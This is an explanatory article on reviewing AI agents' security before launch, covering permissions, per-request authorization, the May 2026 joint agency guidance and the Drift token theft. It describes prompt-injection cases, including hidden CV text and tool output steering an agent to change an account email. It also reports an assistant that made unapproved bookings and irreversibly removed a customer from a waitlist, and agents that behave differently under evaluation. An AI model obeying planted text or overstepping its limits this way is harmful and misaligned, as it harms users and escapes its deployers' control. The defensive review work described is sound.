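# Security review of AI agents before deployment: authentication, permissions, monitoring and high-impact actions

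## What a security review of an AI agent examines

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human supervision. A tool is any function or service that the agent can call, such as one that sends email or queries a database. Before an agent goes live, a security review examines how much damage it could do with its tools and credentials, either by mistake or because an attacker has manipulated it. In May 2026, six national cybersecurity agencies advised organisations, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access. Reviewers check whether a particular agent has such access.

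### From a message to a completed tool call

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses the example of an assistant that prepares a report from approved records and delivers it to a designated recipient. Suppose a finance department runs such an assistant, and an analyst types, "Write the September report from the approved records and email it to our auditor."

The model only reads and writes text. Its standing instructions come from the organisation that deployed the agent, and its memory holds notes from earlier sessions. The tools here are `read_records` and `send_email`. The credentials are the keys and tokens that the record store and the mail server accept. Everything else is surrounding software, an ordinary program that passes text to the model, reads its output and makes the tool calls.

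1. The analyst signs in and the message reaches the surrounding software. The login system decides whether this really is the analyst, and the software decides which tools the analyst's session may use at all.
2. The software assembles a prompt from the instructions, descriptions of the tools, notes from memory and the message. Somebody has had to decide which sources of text may enter that prompt.
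3. The model returns a structured request: the tool name `read_records`, with a folder and a month as arguments. Nothing outside the model has happened yet, and no security decision should rest on this step alone.
4. The software holds the request while a policy decision point, a component outside the model, decides whether to allow it: this agent, for this analyst, on this folder, now.
5. If the answer is yes, the software attaches a credential and sends the call to the record store, which decides for itself whether the credential is valid and covers the folder.
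6. The records come back and the software adds them to the prompt. Any text inside them now sits next to the analyst's request, so the design has to settle how far that text may influence what follows.
7. The model requests `send_email`, with the report and an address. The software repeats steps 4 and 5 under different rules, because permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it. It may also wait for a person to approve. The mail server then sends the message, and a log records the call.

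Real tasks repeat this loop more often. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US standards institute NIST, describes an agent that may fetch tools and data for the model several times within one request.

Some designs leave out step 4, so the model can do whatever the credential permits. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue against this in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. They hold that the model's output should be an input to the authorization decision, never the decision itself.

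### The basic security terms

A principal is a person, program or agent that a system recognises as a separate identity and can hold to account. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) called the principal the unit of accountability in a computer system. Authentication checks that a principal is who or what it claims to be. For example, the mail server verifies the assistant's certificate before it accepts a connection. Authorization determines whether an authenticated principal may carry out a particular action. The mail server can authenticate the assistant and still block it from sending mail to addresses outside the company.

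An access token is a digital credential that a service accepts as proof that its holder has certain access. The record store accepts a token from the assistant, so the assistant never needs the analyst's password. The scope of a token is the set of actions and resources it covers. Services that use OAuth, a common standard for issuing tokens, write scopes as short labels. A token with the scope `files.read`, for example, lets its holder read files but not delete them. Surapani and colleagues point out that `files.read` does not specify which documents the task concerns and does not expire when the task ends. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources, relies on OAuth to authorize access.

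Delegation is when one principal passes some of its authority to another. The analyst delegates to the assistant by asking for the report, and the assistant delegates again if it hands the draft to a second agent for checking. That second agent should only be allowed to read the draft. Plain-language requests make it hard to set such limits, because somebody who writes "triage these tickets" has stated a goal and left the model to infer the operations. A permission grant partly solves this problem. It is the recorded decision that lets an agent carry out named actions on named resources, for a stated principal and time.

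The standard rule for how much access to grant is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user works with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason was that the principle limits the damage from an accident or error. It applies unchanged to agents. For example, an assistant that writes reports from one folder on the finance drive gets read access to that folder and no access to the rest of the drive.

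A confused deputy is a program that a requester with less authority gets to use its greater authority on the requester's behalf. The name comes from a story that Hardy (1988) called "nearly true" in *The Confused Deputy*. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, a compiler had permission to write files in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the file, and the company lost its billing information.

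Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found them inadequate. Making the compiler refuse that one file name would leave the other sensitive files in the directory exposed, while refusing the whole directory would block people with a legitimate reason to write there. He traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, with no way to specify which one applied to a given write. An agent with a powerful credential of its own has the same problem. An employee who isn't allowed to open the salary file can ask the agent for it, and the agent will open it using its own credential.

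Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input, often in a document or web page, that the model follows as if it were an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate for interview. SQL injection is an older attack in which somebody types database commands into a field meant for data. Parameterised queries prevent this because the database engine can never interpret the input as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation between instructions and data, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.

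David C therefore calls such models "inherently confusable" deputies and thinks the problem may never be fully fixed. His argument is based on how current models work, and training can still make attacks succeed less often. Either way, the worst case for a reviewer to plan for is an attacker who can use the agent's tools directly.

### Instructed limits and enforced limits

An instructed limit is a rule written into the assistant's instructions, such as "Never send email outside the company, except to the auditor." It works by influencing what the model writes, and it will probably work most of the time. It can fail if the model instead follows a sentence that an attacker planted in a record, or if the model misjudges an ambiguous case. It can also fail with no attacker and no obvious cause, since the same prompt can produce different actions on different runs.

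An enforced limit is applied outside the model. For example, a mail gateway can hold a list of permitted recipients and reject every other address, whatever the model writes. A reviewer can test whether a limit is enforced by imagining the prompt without the sentence that states it. The limit is only an instruction if the agent could then send the forbidden email.

Enforcement can also fail if the list contains a wrong address or the agent can bypass the gateway. For example, an agent that can run commands on a machine with internet access can send a file out without using email. Preventing such bypasses requires what Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation, meaning that the system checks every access to every object.

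A design in which a second model vets the first model's requests is harder to assess. The check is outside the first model, but the same kind of text can mislead the second. David C emphasizes deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that limits what the system can do regardless of the model's output.

Instructions to the agent are still useful. Telling it to "check that the totals agree before sending" will improve the report, and no mail gateway could enforce that check. However, the instruction should not count as a security control.

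### Why a review designed for ordinary software falls short

In conventional software, the code fixes which function calls which, so a reviewer can trace the possible paths before release. An agent chooses its path while it runs. The reporting assistant could process the records on the company's own machines or send them to a hosted service. Both routes produce the same report, but the second discloses the records to another company. Zhou and Zhang conclude that successfully completing a task does not establish that the agent stayed within its authority. Unpredictable paths also make least privilege harder to apply. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to set minimum access for an agent when nobody can fully predict, at deployment, which actions it will need.

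The reviewer of a payroll program asks whether the program validates its data. Input to an agent poses a different problem, since any document the agent retrieves may act as an instruction. A filter for known phrases offers little protection because an attacker can always find another wording. It helps to distinguish information that influences a decision from information that grants authority. For example, an agent sending records to an auditor may take the address from a trusted company directory, but a request inside a record to send a second copy elsewhere does not authorize the agent to add a recipient, however official the request looks.

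A single task also involves several systems. An agent that can both read records and send email can carry data out of the company, although each ability is harmless alone. Separate reviews of the record store and the mail server would each find nothing wrong. A queued message may still go out after somebody has withdrawn approval for it. The agent's access can also grow after the review without any change to its code. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that is approved to read a calendar and later gains access to email, files or payments because somebody added a tool.

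Plug-ins and shared service accounts gave ordinary software some of these problems long ago. Surapani and colleagues say that none of the security principles they apply is new, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to handle agents within their existing security frameworks. The usual checks on servers, networks and suppliers remain necessary, but they don't cover the agent's authority at the moment of each call.

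### The four questions of the review

Four questions cover that ground. The table gives, for the reporting assistant, the kind of answer that should satisfy a reviewer.

| Question | A satisfactory answer |
| --- | --- |
| Who is acting? | The assistant has an identity that no person or other agent shares, and the record store and mail server authenticate it. |
| What is it permitted to do, and for whom? | A permission grant names the folder, the recipient, the analyst and an end date. A policy decision point compares every call with the grant. |
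| What is recorded? | Each read and each email leaves an entry that links the action to the assistant and to the analyst, in a log that the assistant cannot alter. |
| Which actions need stronger safeguards? | The deployer has classified actions by the cost and reversibility of an error. Reads of approved records go through automatically, and email to a new outside address waits for a person. |

The words "for whom" are there because of Hardy's compiler. A grant that names only the assistant would let any employee borrow its access.

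Booth and colleagues group their questions under similar headings, from identification to auditing. They published questions because NIST wanted answers from industry. The project's web page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"), still shows the status "Soliciting Comments". A reviewer therefore has no finished practice guide from that project to use, and has to base the review on principles and on what has gone wrong elsewhere.

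### Reviewers, evidence and decisions

The organisation that deploys the agent is responsible for the review. A vendor can test its product, but the deployer selects the tools, sets the policies and issues the credentials, and those choices largely determine how much harm an error can do. Within the organisation, the security team is the natural reviewer. It needs the engineers who built the agent to explain it, and the owners of the connected systems to confirm what each credential gives access to. The engineers should not be the only judges of their own work, and a named person who is accountable for the risk should make the final decision.

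An organisation that registers its agents will already have much of the paperwork for the review. The registration record that Surapani and colleagues propose includes the agent's owner, business purpose, permitted tools and logging requirements. It also includes entries that an ordinary program would not need, such as the model, the memory stores, the sources from which the agent retrieves text, its right to create sub-agents and the thresholds for human approval. Reviewers should also ask for the agent's full instructions, the policy rules in the form the software enforces, and a list of all credentials with their scopes and expiry dates.

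Documents show only what the designers intended, so the review also needs tests. The joint guidance recommends threat modelling (working out who might attack the system and how), red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, and trials in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the working environment. For the reporting assistant, a tester might plant an instruction in one of the records to email a copy to an outside address. If the assistant ignores it, that is only weak evidence of safety, because a different wording might have worked. Zhou and Zhang argue that an evaluation should examine which unauthorized effects remain possible, as well as the behaviour testers observe. The tester should therefore also use the assistant's credential to try sending the forbidden email directly, without the model, to see whether any other control blocks it.

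Two more tests take little effort. The tester can revoke the token halfway through a task and check whether the queued email is still sent, and can pick a log entry and try to trace it to the person who made the request.

The review can end in approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. Approval applies only to the configuration the reviewers examined, so a new tool, a changed tool description or a new right to delegate should prompt another review. Wherever possible, conditions should be enforced limits rather than promises to reword the prompt. Examples include a narrower scope, a person's approval before any email to a new recipient, or a trial period with read access only. Refusal is right when the remaining risk is more than the organisation can tolerate. David C similarly concludes that such a system may not be a good use for a language model.

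## The joint guidance of six cybersecurity agencies, May 2026

The advice against broad access comes from a 30-page document by six government agencies. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) produced it with two American agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), and with the national cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. These five countries make up the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026), in *Multi-Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems*, describes the document as the alliance's first cybersecurity guidance specifically about agentic AI.

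The agencies wrote the guidance for government, critical infrastructure and industry. They address the recommendations on designing agents mainly to developers, and those on deploying and operating them to vendors and operators. A company that buys an agent would therefore start with deployment and operation, and use the design recommendations to question the supplier.

The guidance is not binding. NSA (2026) encouraged organisations to adopt the measures, and the document carries a disclaimer that its material is general and not legal advice. It may still matter in practice, as the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), in *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance*, told clients to expect growing compliance demands on agents and to keep defensible records of how they reduced the risks. A pre-launch review file would be one such record.

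The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the risks into five categories. Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs. For example, an attacker could use a procurement agent's access to financial systems to approve payments. Design and configuration risks come from how an organisation builds and sets up the agent. Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, such as disabling security updates because it was told to maximise uptime. Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside services, through which one error can spread. Accountability risks arise when long chains of decisions and scattered logs make it hard to tell what caused an action.

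A pre-launch review can do most about design and configuration risks, because the flaws already exist before the agent handles its first request.

### Design and configuration risks

The agencies describe four flaws under this heading. One is the unvetted third-party component, which is another supplier's software that the organisation connects to its agent, such as a calendar connector. It may have more privileges than it needs. To check, a reviewer should list everything the component's credential can reach, because the product description only states its purpose. The code can also change after the review. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that some tools load new packages while they run, and that attackers publish malicious tools under names similar to those of legitimate ones.

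Another flaw arises when the surrounding software checks only at start-up whether the agent may use a tool, then reuses the stored result. The agencies warn that an attacker can later exploit a stale "allow" decision.

Agent environments are poorly separated when several agents share resources such as a network, a credential or a memory store. An attacker who takes over one agent can then reach the others. The agencies do not specify how much separation is enough. A practical test is to sign in with one agent's credential, from the machine it runs on, and check which other agents' data and tools are accessible.

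The last flaw is an incomplete or outdated allow list, which names the tools, commands or addresses that an agent may use. According to the agencies, gaps in the list can give an agent access beyond its intended privilege. A missing entry should block an action, so the extra access probably arises because many lists cover only part of what an agent can do. For example, a list might name the permitted tools, but one of those tools might run any command it receives. An outdated list may still permit a tool that the agent stopped needing months ago.

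### The customer-support scenario

The agencies combine these flaws in an invented example. It helps readers work out which check would stop which step of the attack, but it cannot show how often such attacks happen.

A company runs an agent that sorts customer-support tickets and calls internal tools to retrieve account information. The company adds a third-party scheduling component without thoroughly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. It has not compared the component's access with its function. A scheduler has to read free appointment times and book one, so it doesn't need the account system. Who can add components also matters. ASD's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026), an update to the agency's catalogue of numbered security controls, adds a control under which only an authorised administrator may consent to a third-party OAuth application.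 Under that control, an ordinary employee could no longer connect a scheduler by clicking "accept".

Next, an attacker compromises the scheduling component. A review can make this less likely but can't rule it out, because the break-in may happen at the supplier. The agencies recommend verifying where components come from and restricting the agent to approved versions of its tools. The version restriction would block a malicious update to software the company runs itself. It would do little for a hosted service, because the supplier's servers can start behaving differently without any change on the company's side. The reviewer should therefore assume that the component will be compromised at some point and ask what an attacker could do with it.

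In the scenario, the agent continues to rely on cached authorization decisions, so the attacker can invoke sensitive account-management functions. The agencies don't explain how, but they mention elsewhere that a tool can send arbitrary instructions back to the model. For example, the component might answer a request for free appointment times with text telling the agent to change the email address on somebody's account, which would make the agent a confused deputy. The attacker could then reset the password.

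Two checks would have stopped this step. If the permission had covered only reading account information, the cached decision would have been of little use to the attacker. Even with a broader permission, a policy decision point that evaluated each request could have rejected the change of address.

From the support agent, the attacker moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds, and gains access to data and money. This is possible because the agents are not properly separated. But a support agent may need to contact a billing agent, such as when a customer reports a double charge, and a boundary that lets through all of the support agent's messages would also let through the attacker's. The billing system therefore has to check the request itself, including whether the ticket exists and whether the amount matches a recorded charge. A refund is also a payment, and the agencies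 want a person to approve high-impact actions in advance.

Limiting the agent's permissions takes the least effort of these checks, and it works even if nobody notices the attack. It can block a dangerous function only when the agent's job does not include that function.

### Start-up checks and per-request checks

Suppose the support agent's job does include changing customers' email addresses. When the agent starts at 9:00, the software checks whether it may use the account tools, finds that it may, and stores that result. At 11:00, text from the compromised scheduler leads the model to request `change_email` for account 4417. The software finds the stored result and makes the call.

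With a policy decision point, the software instead sends a new request for approval at 11:00, listing the agent's identity, the function, the account number and the ticket the agent is working on. The company's rule might be that the agent may change an address only on the account of the customer who opened the ticket, and only after that customer has confirmed the change through a separate channel. Account 4417 belongs to someone else, so the policy decision point denies the request.

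Ruling on every request keeps decisions current. If the security team had discovered the compromise at 10:30 and withdrawn the permission, the policy decision point would have refused the next call, whereas the stored answer would have remained valid until a restart. Ruling on every request also allows the decision to take into account details such as the ticket and the account number, which were not available at 9:00.

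The details matter in the agencies' scenario because nothing suggests that anybody has noticed the attack. A policy decision point that only repeated the 9:00 check would reach the same result at 11:00. A reviewer who is told that "every call is authorized" should therefore ask to see the rule and the information it uses. Some of that information must come from outside the model. If the model supplies the ticket number, an attacker who controls the model's output can name a ticket that belongs to the owner of account 4417.

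The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend checking each request at a central policy decision point and requiring fresh cryptographic proof of the agent's identity before every privileged call. The proof of identity would not have helped in this scenario, because the request came from the real support agent. Checking each request would still let the attacker do whatever the rule permits for the current ticket, such as reading that customer's account.

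Checking each call with the policy decision point also makes the call slightly slower, and somebody has to decide what happens when the policy decision point is unavailable. The agencies' general recommendation is that an agent should stop and escalate to a person when the situation is uncertain. Engineers may want to store decisions for a short time to reduce the delay, but a withdrawn permission can then keep working until the storage time runs out. If decisions are stored for five minutes, an agent that makes one call per second could make 300 calls after its permission is withdrawn. That may be acceptable for reading a public price list, but it is too many for refunds.

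A policy decision point also needs a rule for combining the user's access with the agent's. In its September changes, ASD recommends applying both the access controls of the user who invokes the agent and an authorization specific to the agent and its task, and allowing only what both permit:

effective permissions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions for the task

For example, the analyst who uses the reporting assistant may be able to open both the approved records and the payroll files. If the task's authorization covers only the approved records, the assistant can open only those. The rule also solves the problem Hardy described, at least where there is a clear user.

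The support agent is a harder case because it starts work when a ticket arrives, possibly without any employee having asked it to. A reviewer has to find out whom the system treats as the invoking user. If it is the customer, the agent can reach only that customer's account, but if it is a shared service account with access to all customers, the user's side of the formula excludes almost nothing.

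### What a reviewer can verify before launch

The agencies arrange their recommendations by stage, from an agent's design to its operation. The table groups some of them under the four review questions. The middle column lists what a reviewer can determine before launch, and the right-hand column lists what becomes clear only once the agent is in use.

| Question | Before launch | Only in operation |
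| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is acting? | The agent has its own keys, and services refuse any key that is missing from the register of agents. | The register still matches the agents that are actually running. |
| What is it permitted to do, and for whom? | Calls to tools outside the allow list fail. The agent cannot change its own privileges. Credentials expire when the job ends. | The agent's access has not grown, and the allow list is still up to date. |
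| What is recorded? | A test call appears in the log in readable form, and the agent has no write access to the log. | Alerts pick out real anomalies, and staff can find them in a log of realistic size. |
| Which actions need stronger safeguards? | The organisation has classified actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. High-impact actions wait for a person. | The classification still holds when the agent combines tools in ways nobody expected. |

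A tester can check most items in the middle column with a yes-or-no test whose result doesn't depend on how the model behaves. For example, the tester can try an unregistered key or attempt to overwrite a log entry.

For the rest, the agencies recommend phased deployment. The agent starts with limited access and autonomy, which the organisation expands or rolls back based on continuous evaluation. This works better if the reviewer writes down the conditions for expansion in advance. For the support agent, the condition might be a month of read-only work in which staff check a sample of its proposed account changes. Without a written condition, the agent may get more access just because nothing has visibly gone wrong.

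Red teaming and sandbox trials before launch provide weaker evidence than tests of the settings. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may behave differently while they are being evaluated. They also write that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible", although their guidance includes a set of recommendations on evaluation. These trials can still reveal problems that need fixing, but a pass shouldn't lead the reviewer to accept broader permissions.

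Some of the recommendations also offer less assurance than they appear to. The agencies suggest a secondary agent that validates new tasks against policy, redundant agents that check each other's outputs, and approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions. A reviewer can confirm that the additional agents exist, but will find it much harder to confirm that they would fail independently, especially if they all use the same model and read the same planted text.

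### Low-risk tasks and high-impact actions

In their introduction, the agencies tell organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Later they recommend issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when needed and, where the stakes are high, requiring both agreement among several agents and human approval. It is not obvious why an agent limited to low-risk tasks would need any of these controls.

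A low-risk task can lead to a high-impact action. ABC News reported an example in August 2026, which ASD (2026) cited to illustrate the risks described in the guidance. A user had asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. Booking a gym class is a low-risk task, so classifying the task would not have prevented the harm, and safeguards have to apply to the actions. The agencies likewise recommend controls to ensure that agents approved for low-risk tasks cannot move on to riskier activities by themselves.

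The two pieces of advice could also apply at different times. In their conclusion, the agencies recommend deploying agents incrementally, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks". The safeguards would then be for later stages, when an agent is trusted with more autonomy. However, the rule in the introduction has no time limit. The announcement by ASD (2026) advised organisations in one sentence both to deploy incrementally and to limit agents to low-risk tasks.

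If safeguards counted as lowering the risk, a payment that needs a person's approval would be a low-risk action and the contradiction would disappear. But the rule would become nearly meaningless, because almost any task would qualify with enough safeguards.

Some passages conflict under any reading. The agencies recommend separating "high-risk agents" into distinct domains, although an organisation that followed the rule strictly would have no such agents. They address operators of critical infrastructure and begin by observing that agents already support mission-critical capabilities there. They also warn against broad access, "especially to sensitive data", which suggests that narrow access might be acceptable, but the next sentence excludes sensitive tasks altogether.

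The reporting assistant, for example, handles an unpublished finance report, which most companies would treat as sensitive. It also emails the report outside the company, and the agencies name network egress (data leaving the network) as an example of an action where an error has serious consequences. On a strict reading, the company should not deploy the assistant, even with a single permitted recipient, but on the incremental reading, the company could deploy it if a person approved every email.

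ASD has since moved its manual closer to the more permissive reading. In September, it amended a control that had asked for AI applications to flag risky actions, as defined by the organisation, for human approval. The control now requires human approval before an AI application executes sensitive or high-impact actions, which makes sense only if some organisations let AI applications carry out sensitive actions. A reviewer can reasonably treat the low-risk rule as the default and require a written exception, signed by the person accountable for the risk, for anything beyond it.

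The agencies ask organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility but provide no thresholds, which leaves open what counts as low risk. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the six agencies, has outlined a framework for estimating how risky an agent's actions are in cyber defence. The lowest-risk actions are often those in which the agent advises a person and does not touch a system directly. Dave Chismon, the centre's chief technology officer for architecture, said that more research was needed on how to prove that supposedly low-risk actions really are low-risk. A reviewer should therefore ask for the reasoning behind a "low-risk" label before relying on it.

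### Missing priorities and pass criteria

The chapter on best practices contains more than 100 bullet points, and the agencies do not rank them. Human approval for high-impact actions has the same formal standing as avoiding persuasive language in tool descriptions. This is a problem for a small organisation that can implement only ten of the measures and has to choose which.

Many of the recommendations also lack a pass criterion. For example, two competent reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about whether the same agent implements "robust input validation". Words such as "strong", "comprehensive" and "regular" cause the same difficulty elsewhere in the document. The recommendation to deny access to any key missing from the register, by contrast, is easy to test.

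The agencies intended the document to be used within an organisation's existing security frameworks, a point that CISA (2026) put first in its own summary of the recommendations. Those frameworks already reflect the organisation's priorities and tolerance for risk. A single ranking for all organisations would probably be wrong for many of them, since a hospital and an online shop have different things to lose.

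This reply is convincing for ordinary controls such as patching, encryption and credential storage, but much weaker for controls specific to agents. The agencies acknowledge that relevant standards are immature and that governance designed for people does not always carry over to agents. In May 2026, a reviewer could not count on an existing framework to include a test of how an agent handles planted instructions.

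ASD has since filled part of this gap by adding seven controls specifically for agents to its manual in September. It recommends giving each agent a unique identity and keeping a register of each agent's owner, purpose, credentials, tools, permissions and data repositories. Other controls cover limiting agents to the minimum set of tools, the combined authorization described above, and central logging of all tool calls, external requests and outputs.

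The advice on external content has become much more specific. In May, the agencies wrote that agents should consider how trustworthy a data source is when making decisions, which leaves the judgement to the model. The September control requires the system to treat retrieved content as untrusted throughout processing and to prevent it from overriding access controls, tool permissions or approval requirements. A tester can check this by planting a document with a false waiver of the approval step and checking whether the next high-impact action still waits for a person's approval.

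The new controls are still recommendations, and some need interpretation, such as the one that logs contain "sufficient detail" to support an investigation. The controls are also unranked, so reviewers have to set their own priorities. The support scenario suggests starting with controls that limit the damage even when the model follows an attacker's instructions, such as narrow permissions and separate credentials. Filters and additional checking agents can come later.

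### Other official guidance and later changes

*Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), which the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI wrote with Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, has a wider scope than the joint guidance and covers systems based on language models in general. Under zero trust, no user or component is trusted merely because it is inside the network or passed an earlier check. The paper's main recommendations are similar to those of the joint guidance and include limited access rights and human supervision of critical decisions.

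NIST is working on control overlays, which differ more in form. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, derived by adapting a standard baseline to a particular use. An overlay for agents would specify which controls to apply, so a reviewer wouldn't have to choose them from a long list. NIST's proposed use cases include single-agent and multi-agent systems, but the annotated outline on its project page is for predictive AI.

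The joint guidance has changed little since May on the points that matter most here. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), an edition issued in July and modified in September, advises organisations in its introduction to adopt agentic AI "cautiously", where the May version had "with security in mind". It keeps the rule about low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but does not define either term or explain how the rule fits with the safeguards for high-impact actions.

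The joint guidance briefly recommends developing and testing procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromise. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that NIST, CISA and NSA published ten voluntary practices in October 2026 for preparing for, responding to and reporting incidents in which an agent gets out of control. Most of that work happens after launch, but the preparation belongs in the review. For the support agent, the reviewer could ask who can revoke its credentials at night and have that person do it once in a test environment.

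## The theft of Drift's access tokens, 2025: how an agent proves its identity

The attack in the agencies' support scenario begins with a compromised third-party component. A real attack began this way in August 2025, nine months before the guidance appeared. The component was Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Drift is owned by Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams. According to The Record, companies typically track their contact with customers by integrating Drift with other systems, including Salesforce, a cloud service that stores customer records.

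To connect Drift to Salesforce, a customer's administrator logs in to Salesforce and authorizes Drift. Drift then holds OAuth tokens that Salesforce accepts in place of a login. Salesloft kept these tokens in its own cloud environment. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out that a customer that enabled Drift had extended its trust boundary into Salesloft's cloud, though most customers probably saw only an approved app.

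### From a GitHub account to customers' records

The intrusion began months before the theft. Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the page where the company posted its updates, says that an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code, from March to June 2025. The intruder downloaded content from several repositories, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. Mandiant, the security firm Salesloft hired to investigate, also found that the intruder had searched for secrets and copied some stored in environment variables, settings that a program reads when it runs. The intruder then entered Drift's environment on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and took the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations.

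How the intruder got from GitHub into AWS is less clear. When Salesloft published its first findings, CyberScoop noted that the company had not explained how either break-in happened or why it stored the tokens in the cloud environment. SpecterOps attributes the move into AWS to deployment secrets that Salesloft kept in GitHub. Mandiant's closing summary mentions stolen secrets, which is consistent with this, but does not confirm that the intruder used them to enter AWS.

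From 8 to 18 August, the thief used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report by Google's threat researchers and Mandiant, reproduces some of the queries. The thief counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, then downloaded records, including up to 10,000 cases in one query. Afterwards the thief searched the data for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a service that stores large data sets. These credentials could give access to other systems, and Larsen and colleagues think that collecting them was the main purpose.

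On 9 August, the thief also used tokens for another integration, Drift Email, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. On 26 August, investigators passed on Salesloft's statement that customers without a Salesforce connection were unaffected. On 28 August, they confirmed the email access and advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

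Google's threat researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that more than 700 organisations were "potentially impacted". This figure is usually given as the number of victims, but it is not a count of confirmed thefts. Larsen and colleagues write only of "numerous" Salesforce instances.

### Revoking the tokens

On 20 August, twelve days after the thief first used the stolen tokens, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Revoking only the access tokens would have achieved little, because a refresh token lets its holder obtain new ones without anyone logging in again.

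Other integrations took longer. Google revoked the Drift Email tokens after the discovery on 28 August. Salesloft replaced the client keys it managed centrally for OAuth connections, which invalidated the affected tokens. It could not do the same for customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys, so they had to revoke each key in the other service's settings. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September.

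A reviewer can prepare for a token theft by checking that the agent's list of credentials shows who can revoke each one and where. If the agent comes from an outside supplier, the list should include the credentials the supplier holds.

The failure lay in the credentials, not the model's behaviour. The investigators describe no manipulated conversation with the chatbot and no prompt injection. The thief presented valid tokens directly to Salesforce, which returned the data. Stealing the same tokens from an ordinary web application would have exposed the same records, and testing the chatbot's answers would not have revealed the problem. According to SecurityWeek, Salesloft said that the campaign did not result from a weakness in Drift. That may be true of the chat software, but the thief took the tokens from Drift's own cloud environment.

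Customers could also have protected themselves without depending on Salesloft's security, by accepting Drift's tokens only from the published set of internet addresses that Drift used. Of the 20 addresses that Larsen and colleagues linked to the attack, 18 were exits of Tor, a network that hides where its users are, and this rule would have blocked requests from them. The thief might then have sent the queries from inside Drift's AWS environment, but Salesloft would have had a better chance of noticing that.

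### Five ways for an agent to authenticate

Salesforce accepted the tokens because possession was the only proof it required. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post based on industry comments, says that static API keys and bearer tokens do not prove identity, since anyone who gets hold of one can use it. Stronger methods exist, but each has its own weaknesses.

An API key is a long random string that a service assigns to a customer. The agent sends it with every call, and the service looks it up. API keys often have no expiry date and give access to everything the interface offers. If several agents share a key, the service can't tell them apart. NIST adds that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

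A service accepts a bearer token from whoever presents it. The token can have an expiry date and a limited scope, which makes it better than a typical API key, but a copy works as well as the original. Drift's OAuth tokens were evidently bearer tokens.

If a token is bound to a private key, the agent must also prove that it holds the key. In Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an extension of OAuth, the agent creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one to itself. The server that issues the token writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token. For each call, the agent signs a short statement that includes the type of request, the address it is sent to and the time. The service checks that the statement is recent and that the key used to sign it matches the fingerprint. Someone who copies only the token cannot produce the signature.

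This protection depends on where the private key is stored. If it is kept with the token, a thief may copy both. A hardware module can sign without releasing the key, but an intruder who controls the agent's server can still request signatures from the module. Key-bound tokens would have protected Drift's customers only if the thief had been unable to copy the keys or use them to sign.

Mutual TLS authenticates the agent at the connection level. In TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, normally only the server proves its identity with a certificate. In mutual TLS, the agent also presents a certificate and signs part of the opening exchange with its private key. A common weakness is a proxy in front of the service that handles the TLS connection and forwards the agent's name as plain text. Anyone who can bypass the proxy and reach the service can then claim to be the agent.

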